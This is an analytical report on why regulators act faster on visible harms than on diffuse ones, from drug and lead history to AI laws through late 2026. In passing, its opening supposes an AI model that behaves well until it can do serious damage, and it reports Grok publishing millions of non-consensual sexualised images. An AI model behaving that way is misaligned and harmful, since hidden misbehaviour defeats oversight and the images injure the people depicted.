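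Near-miss reports help least with failures that never occur in a milder form. The United crew's near miss was a warning because the next crew faced the same approach with the same instructions. A model that behaved well until it had the means to do serious damage would produce no near misses to report.

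## Why visible harms prompt regulation: psychological and historical studies

The FAA began collecting reports of near misses only after the TWA crash of 1974. Congress tightened the law on certifying aircraft in 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes. Scholars commonly say that new regulation follows a crisis, tragedy or scandal, as Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin note in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007).

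The pattern may be weaker than it looks, because anyone who starts from a law and searches backwards will usually find some disaster but will miss the disasters that led to no law. The pattern also does not explain why a disaster should matter so much when steady losses may harm more people. Scholars have offered explanations based on interests, attention, judgement and proof.

### Interests, attention, judgement and proof

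The health chatbot's 200 extra kidney injuries a year, spread across a million users, raise each person's risk by only one in 5,000. Few people would join a campaign over so small a risk, while the maker has a strong reason to lobby against a costly rule. Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Each member of a large group benefits from a campaign whether or not she helps, so self-interested people leave the work to others. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, notes that scholars came to call this the "zero contribution thesis". Taken literally, it is too strong, since people do join environmental groups. But the problem is real for goods such as clean air. As an essay by Melnick sets out, each citizen gains a little from them, while the costs fall on relatively few companies. Coglianese adds that voters have little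 incentive even to learn about policy proposals.

Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* classes rules that cost a few people a lot and benefit many people a little as "entrepreneurial politics". James Q. Wilson, who developed the idea, thought such rules need a senator, journalist or campaigner to act for people who have not organised themselves. A scandal makes the public more likely to listen to that person.

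Lawmakers can also deal with only a few subjects at a time. Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public concern about a problem rises suddenly, then fades as people get bored or discover what a solution would cost. John Kingdon added in 1984 that a proposal can advance when a recognised problem, a ready plan and a favourable political mood coincide, and that such openings seldom last long. In 1997 Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", the sudden disasters that create these openings. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills before it passed a law in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska.

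Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein (1999) focused more on how people misjudge the size of a risk. People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example. News of one case makes the danger seem greater, which creates demand for more news, and some people who doubt the danger keep quiet so as not to seem callous. Kuran and Sunstein called this an "availability cascade". This problem differs from limited attention, because a lawmaker who knew the exact size of every risk would still have time for only a few of them.

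Even a lawmaker with unlimited time and perfect judgement would need proof of harm. In the 1930s the FDA tried to keep fruit off the market if it carried too much lead and arsenic from insecticides. David Cavers explains in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the agency had the extremely difficult task of convincing a jury that what looked like an infinitesimal amount of poison endangered health. Reformers wanted to give the agency's limits the force of law, so that it would have to prove only that the fruit exceeded them. A legal limit on a chatbot's failure rate would similarly spare a regulator from having to show that a missing warning had injured a particular person.

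### Experiments with donations

Psychologists have tested part of the judgement explanation by asking whether people care more about a particular victim than about statistics. The best-known experiments are in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). Participants at a university in Pennsylvania received $5 for an unrelated survey, then a letter inviting them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing severe hunger. Others gave statistics, such as food shortages affecting three million children in Malawi. In the first experiment, half of the 121 participants began by reading a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. A later experiment, with 159 people, included a letter that combined Rokia's story with the statistics.

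| Average donation | Rokia | Statistics | Rokia and statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 | Not tested |
| First experiment, after the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 | Not tested |
| Later experiment | $2.38 | $1.14 | $1.43 |

The lesson led people to give similar amounts to the two appeals, but only by halving what they gave to Rokia. Small and colleagues think sympathy for one child comes automatically, and that careful thought weakens it without creating sympathy for millions of others. However, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. The letters also differed in several ways, since only Rokia's had a photograph and a personal story.

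In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) asked people to donate towards a house for a poor family. They told some people that the charity had already selected the family, and others that it would do so later. People gave more when the charity had already chosen, even though nobody learned which family it was.

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, tested four possible causes of the effect and found strong support for only one: people judge a harm by the share of a group it affects. A disease that kills all 100 members of a group seems much more disturbing than one that kills 100 people across a whole country. A single named victim is a group of one, so the share is 100%. If this is right, people's reactions to a diffuse harm depend partly on the denominator used to report it. For example, the extra kidney injuries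 can be reported as affecting 0.02% of the chatbot's users or as a 10% rise in injuries.

Later evidence for the effect is much weaker. Lee and Feeley's *The identifiable victim effect* (2016) combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05. In the first Rokia experiment, where donations had a standard deviation of about $2, that would mean a gap of roughly 20 cents instead of $1.66. The effect seemed reliable mainly in particular cases, such as requests for money with a photograph of a poor child. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the Rokia experiments, in which Maier and colleagues (2024) found no effect. They also reanalysed the studies that Lee and Feeley had combined, allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and put the average effect close to zero.

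*Helping one or helping many?* combined 95 samples totaling 13,259 people and found that larger groups of victims tended to attract less help. However, at least one large replication has since found no such difference.

This leaves little support for the idea that governments act because people naturally care more about a named victim than about a number. But the experiments measured gifts of up to $5 from people who had to read the letter researchers gave them. Newspaper readers see only what editors choose to print, which is mostly events. A disaster could therefore change the law by attracting attention or supplying proof, even if people have no built-in preference for identifiable victims.

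### The poisoned medicine of 1937

In June 1933, Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to replace the weak American drug law of 1906. Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the bill, describes its opponents as numerous and scattered, not the few large firms that Olson's argument might suggest. One trade association had about 40,000 members, mostly retail druggists, and every member of the House had some affected business in his district. The industries also had journals and associations to keep them informed, which consumers mostly lacked. Newspapers feared losing advertisements and barely covered the bill. The New York Times seems to have put it on the front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

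In September 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began shipping a raspberry-flavoured liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its safety, and no law required safety tests. The medicine killed 105 people, many of them children with sore throats, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995). *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) explains that the FDA could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to recover it.

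Cavers thought that Congress would have passed some kind of law anyway. The deaths led directly to one late addition to the bill, which required a maker to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. This provision was the origin of the approval system that Hinton now wants for AI. Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier versions of the bill.

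The deaths did much less to advance the rest of the reformers' programme. In January 1938, about three months later, the House rejected fines for false advertising of food, drugs and cosmetics. In March Congress left control of such advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, which Cavers considered a weak enforcer. False claims could also kill. Cavers mentions Banbar, a harmless weed extract sold as a treatment for diabetes. A patient who took it instead of insulin would die, but the apparent cause would be the diabetes. A court acquitted Banbar's maker. In 1935 the Senate had voted to limit repeated seizures of mislabelled medicines unless they were "imminently dangerous to health", which would have protected products like Banbar.

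Earlier victims had not persuaded Congress either. In 1937 the head of the FDA, Walter Campbell, pointed out that dinitrophenol, a slimming drug, had caused many deaths and cases of blindness and was still doing so. Its victims were as identifiable as the elixir's, but their injuries came over several years. The elixir deaths came within weeks, and chemists traced them to one ingredient in one company's product. This contrast fits the explanations based on attention and proof better than the one based on sympathy. The attention that mattered seems to have been Congress's, since five months after the law passed, consumer groups were still asking the FDA what had happened to the bill.

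### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought patients were paying too much. His bill was losing momentum when doctors discovered that thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, caused severe birth defects. The FDA had not approved it, because a reviewer, Frances Kelsey, was worried by reports of nerve damage. But the American manufacturer had already supplied it to doctors for loosely organised trials on about 20,000 patients, 17 of whom later reported having babies with deformities. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, Kefauver alerted the press in July 1962 to revive his bill. *New Rules for New Drugs* (Edgar and Rothman, 1990) reports that both houses of Congress then passed a version of it unanimously.

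*Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, says that Senator Kefauver's bill had lost most of its provisions for increasing price competition by the time it passed. Congress did make the approval system stricter. Before 1962 a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected, but now it had to wait for the agency to approve it. The company also had to prove that the drug was effective, although nobody had questioned whether thalidomide worked.

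As one would expect from Kingdon's account, the disaster largely determined when Congress acted, but people who had spent years preparing legislation determined much of what it did. The provisions against diffuse harms, misleading advertisements in 1938 and high prices in 1962, fared badly.

### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

Governments have also regulated harms without identifiable victims. American companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines run more smoothly. The first visible deaths were among workers who made the additive, including five at a New Jersey refinery in 1924. Sales stopped but resumed in 1926, with precautions for the workers. Nobody could identify a particular child whom exhaust fumes had harmed.

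Suppose lead lowers children's scores on an intelligence test by an average of three points. No parent could notice this, because scores typically differ from the average by about 15 points. But a researcher who compared 1,000 heavily exposed children with 1,000 others would find a gap more than four times as large as chance would normally produce. Herbert Needleman and colleagues made a smaller comparison of this kind in 1979, measuring the lead in children's shed milk teeth. National surveys then showed that the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, as the use of leaded petrol declined. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90%.

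Other changes besides measurement helped regulators limit lead in petrol. Refiners had begun selling unleaded petrol widely in the mid-1970s because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers fitted to control other pollutants. In *Ethyl Corporation v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court also eased the problem of proof that had frustrated the FDA over fruit. It held that the EPA could act on evidence of a significant risk, without first proving that lead from petrol had harmed people.

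Governments first acted to protect the ozone layer on the basis of a prediction. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Worldwide limits took longer, and measurements helped bring them about. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. A NASA satellite had recorded the same loss, but its software had flagged the low readings as possible errors. Newspapers could then print satellite maps of a "hole", which made a slow loss look more like an event. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had fully settled what caused the hole. It helped that DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell substitutes.

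Even good measurements may lead to little regulation when a rule would be expensive for many industries at once. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, but governments have not yet agreed on limits as strict as those for CFCs.

### Whether favouring visible harm is a mistake

Some critics think disasters produce bad rules. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) calls the American drug laws "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and objects to their reliance on animal tests. It argues that tests on pregnant rats and mice would not have revealed thalidomide's danger. Tests on rabbits could have, so the example is a better argument against the choice of animals than against testing. Herder's criticism in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* (2023) is milder. He accepts that drug disasters create the political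 will for reform, but warns that concentrating on one drug can hide faults in the institution that regulates it.

Visible harm can also distort decisions after a law has passed. When an official approves a dangerous drug, everyone can see the victims, but when she delays a good one, some patients die of their disease and few people blame the delay. Edgar and Rothman argue that after 1962 the FDA had every incentive to avoid approving dangerous drugs, even if that meant making larger mistakes by delaying good ones. Critics claimed that the average time to get a drug approved had risen from about two years to ten, though others strongly disputed their argument. The AIDS epidemic changed the politics because the people waiting for drugs became visible too, and they demanded faster access.

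The case for prioritizing visible harm is that the evidence for it is usually better. A chemist could find the poison in a bottle of the elixir, whereas a rise in national injury figures may have several causes. But a harm with weaker evidence should still get some weight. Suppose one rule would almost certainly prevent 100 injuries a year. Another, at the same cost, would prevent 1,000 if the statistics have been read correctly, and there is a 30% chance that they have. The second rule is better because it would prevent 300 injuries a year on average. If the chance were only 5%, the first would be better.

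Whether a regulator can prove a harm depends partly on how hard anyone has looked for it. Much of the evidence of a visible harm appears without an investigation, but somebody has to pay to investigate a diffuse one. A regulator can reasonably act first on what she can prove. But if she waits for proof of diffuse harms without paying for measurements, she will neglect them however serious they are.

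Persuading lawmakers to ignore vivid cases would probably not help. Without the elixir and thalidomide cases, Congress would more likely have passed weaker drug laws than stronger laws on advertising and prices. Routine measurement seems more promising, partly because it can begin before anyone knows which harm will matter. The blood samples that showed the fall in Americans' exposure to lead came from a general survey of health and nutrition, not an investigation of petrol.

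## The record of AI laws since 2023

Lawmakers have passed rules on both visible and diffuse harms from AI. If visible harms prompt regulation more readily, the rules on them should arrive sooner or survive better. A European law of July 2026 allows an unusually direct comparison, because it banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent and postponed the duties for software used in hiring, credit and public services.

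### One European law, two kinds of harm

The duties for these high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026 under the EU's AI Act of 2024. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay as part of a package to simplify the Act. The proposal did not include a ban on sexual images.

Six weeks later, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in real photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. It published 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. They also report that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample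 of 20,000, which implies about 23,000 in total.

Women could recognise themselves in these pictures, and Grok had published each one under its own name in a dated post. Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations within weeks. In March the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a version of the package that included a ban, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators agreed on the final terms on 7 May. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* described the ban as coming "in the wake of the Grok scandal".

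The result was the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, eleven months after the flood of images began. The regulation also delayed the duties for hiring, credit and public services by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products to 2 August 2028.

The European Union justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original date could greatly increase companies' costs. It justified the ban by citing the severe harm to victims and the "urgent need" for a prohibition. The two members of Parliament who led the negotiations stressed different parts of the law. In *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the final vote, Arba Kokalari said "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act",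 while Michael McNamara said that nudification apps "impact real people, overwhelmingly women". Hiring software that ranks a woman too low also harms her, but she is unlikely to find out.

The Commission proposed the delay before the Grok images appeared, so the images cannot have caused it. But they did lead to a new prohibition in a package meant to reduce regulatory burden, which is strong evidence that visible harm can change a law quickly.

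The regulation partly addresses bias by allowing more companies to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, to check their systems for discrimination, though it does not require these additional companies to check. It also meets Jacobs and colleagues' objection to the Commission's proposal by requiring outside bodies to examine the AI's technical documentation as well as the maker's procedures. Machinery is an exception, because lawmakers moved it to a separate regulation that will get its own AI requirements.

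### When is an image "reproducible"?

The ban covers systems whose purpose is to make the forbidden images. It also covers a general image generator if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation does not define "reproducible", but a sensible reading is that a user who tries can get such an image again. If the word meant that the same request must always produce the same image, a provider could escape the ban by letting its model sample at random.

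The explanatory part of the law supports this second reading, because it allows safeguards that either prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of producing them. The ban therefore permits some failures, but nobody has set the permitted rate. If Grok had received 1.8 million forbidden requests and blocked 99.9% of them, it would still have published 1,800 images.

An assessor can usually recognise a failure from one picture, although she may need to ask whether the person consented. Lawmakers made this possible by defining the forbidden images narrowly. The European Union's ban, as published in the Official Journal, covers only realistic images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and excludes partly nude images that show neither. Many of the pictures that caused the outcry showed women in bikinis or underwear. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized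 Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of the images it analysed. Some of these images would probably fall outside the ban, though other laws may cover them.

### Laws that followed individual victims

The American TAKE IT DOWN Act has a similar history. In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to make nude images from ordinary photographs of her and other girls, then shared them. Her family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove them. She and her mother then campaigned for the bill with Senator Ted Cruz, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

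The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. This duty began in May 2026, so it did not yet apply when Grok's images spread. The duty also requires no test of the AI system, because the victim finds the image and reports it.

Laws on companion chatbots, which hold long personal conversations with users, came after suicides by teenagers. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot from Character.AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. Both families sued the companies behind the chatbots. In October 2025, Governor Newsom of California signed SB 243, a companion chatbot law that Setzer's mother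 had supported.

The victims of these deaths are known, but it is harder to say which output was the failure, because each message may look acceptable while the user becomes more isolated over several months. SB 243 mostly requires procedures instead of forbidding particular answers. An operator must publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are children that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Injured users can sue the operator.

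On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that this could amount to a ban on children using such products. Both bills concerned the same victims, but a model that samples at random could hardly meet AB 1064's condition.

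### What happened to Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 was the first broad US state law on AI. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how the systems treat groups of people. Companies using such systems to make decisions about jobs, loans or housing would have had to assess the systems' effects. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the start date moved from February to June 2026.

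The Colorado AI Act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. A person who gets an unfavourable decision can ask for an explanation, correct false data and request a human review where this is commercially reasonable.

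These rights help with mistakes that one person can find. If the software rejects an applicant because it recorded two years of experience instead of twelve, she can correct the figure and ask someone to reconsider. But if the software ranks women slightly lower than equally qualified men, her file may contain no errors, and a reviewer who sees only her application cannot notice the pattern. Discrimination laws still apply, but she would need evidence about many other applicants to use them.

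The Senate passed the bill by 34 votes to one and the House by 57 to six, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). In the same session, the legislature passed a law on chatbots used by children that includes suicide prevention, according to Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*. It also passed a bill against using surveillance data to set individual prices and wages, but Polis vetoed it. Within a few months, Colorado had therefore adopted a rule that followed visible deaths, weakened a rule on diffuse harm and vetoed another.

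The replacement still faces opposition. In October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado to give companies at least 12 months to comply after the state publishes the final rules (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. As of 20 November, the law was still due to take effect on 1 January (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

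### New York City's missing audits

New York City kept its law on hiring software, but few employers seem to act on it. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that relies on such software must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the results. The auditor divides the share of each group that the software selects by the highest share for any group, but the law sets no minimum for this ratio. If the software selects 50% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 0.9.

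In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these audits on the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18. The rules cover only software that largely determines the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its software does, so an outsider cannot tell whether the other 373 employers broke the law.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits, since one with a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. The maximum fine for a first violation is only $500.

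The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the city had received two complaints about hiring software in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Applicants could hardly have complained more, because they do not know what the software did with other applicants.

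### How many applicants a bias test needs

Even a diligent auditor would struggle to detect modest bias at one employer. Suppose that software selects 50% of men and 45% of women from equally qualified groups. With 100 applicants in each group, chance typically moves the gap between the two rates by about seven percentage points, so an observed gap of five would mean little. For a reliable test, the number she needs in each group is

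n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. An employer with 200 applicants of each sex per year would need almost eight years to collect enough data, and its software would change long before then.

Most jobs have far more applicants than places, which makes the test harder. If the software selects 5% of men and 4.5% of women, the ratio is still 0.9, but the auditor needs about 28,400 applicants per group. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so neither example would attract their attention. Yet in the first example, with selection rates of 50% and 45%, 10,000 women would receive 500 fewer offers than 10,000 equally qualified men.

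A city could get enough data sooner by combining figures from employers that use the same software. Sixteen employers, each with 100 applicants per group, would supply 1,600 per group. An analyst should compare men and women within each employer before combining the results, because otherwise a difference between employers could look like bias in the software.

A laboratory may need even fewer cases if it submits the same CV twice and changes only the name. Suppose a woman's name turns an acceptance into a rejection for 5% of CVs and never has the opposite effect. Submitting about 160 CVs in both versions would then give an 80% chance of detecting the bias. The laboratory will need more CVs if the software also changes its verdicts at random, because some pairs will then differ for reasons unrelated to the name.

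Bias is therefore much easier to certify against than New York's method suggests, at least when a name triggers it. The CV test would miss software that penalises career breaks, which women take more often than men, unless the laboratory also varied the breaks. Finding causes that nobody thought to test still requires data from real applicants.

### How well the record supports the claim

| Law | Type of harm | Passed | First planned start | Position in early December 2026 |
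|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring-audit law | Diffuse | December 2021 | January 2023 | In force since July 2023, with few audits found |
| EU duties for hiring, credit and public services | Diffuse | June 2024 | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Colorado's AI Act | Diffuse | May 2024 | February 2026 | Replaced before it took effect |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Visible | May 2025 | May 2025 for the crimes, May 2026 for platforms | In force |
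| California's SB 243 | Visible | October 2025 | January 2026 | In force |
| EU ban on sexual images | Visible | July 2026 | December 2026 | In force |

The table is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that lawmakers act only on visible harm. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 largely to protect rights, and its high-risk list covers many decisions in which people may never learn that software treated them unfairly. Colorado and New York City also acted without a famous victim. California passed SB 53, which requires reports of catastrophic incidents, before any had happened. California's rules on automated decisions, which concern mostly diffuse harms, start on the same day as Colorado's new law.

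The Dutch benefits scandal can explain only part of the AI Act's content. Officials had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring system. Journalists and members of parliament made this diffuse harm visible by finding the families and comparing their cases, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. But the Commission had published its plans for an AI law almost a year earlier.

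Lawmakers do pass rules on diffuse harms, but those rules seem more likely to be delayed or weakened before companies have to obey them. Six laws are too few to establish this, especially since the older ones have had more time to be delayed or weakened. Nobody yet knows how well companies will obey the newer ones.

Cost could explain much of the difference. A ban on using AI to undress people in photographs costs most honest companies little, whereas the high-risk duties affect banks, insurers and employers across Europe. Critics of the delay accused Europe of caving in to Big Tech, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed Colorado's original law. xAI later sued to block it, and the state agreed to pause enforcement. The replacement kept cheap duties, such as notices,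 and dropped expensive ones. AB 1064 is the most useful case for separating cost from the visibility of harm. The bill failed even though its supporters could point to children who had died, and it might have shut companies out of a whole market.

The federal government also put pressure on Colorado. An executive order of December 2025 criticised the state's law by name. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the administration was still targeting the law in July 2026, two months after its repeal. This opposition was partly ideological, and cost and the visibility of victims don't fully explain it.

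The shortage of standards was also a real reason for the European delay, since makers would have had to set their own pass marks. But lawmakers accepted vague terms when they wanted to act quickly. The ban requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and companies had only four months to comply, with no technical standard to follow. Missing standards seem to have delayed rules that already had powerful opponents more than the rule most politicians wanted.

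How easily a failure can be defined probably affects the form of a rule more than whether it passes. The failure that contributes to a suicide is hard to define, but California still passed a law. It required procedures because it could not easily forbid particular answers. New York's ratio is easy to define and calculate, but few audits have resulted. Employers hold the figures, and the city waited for complaints from applicants who could not see them.
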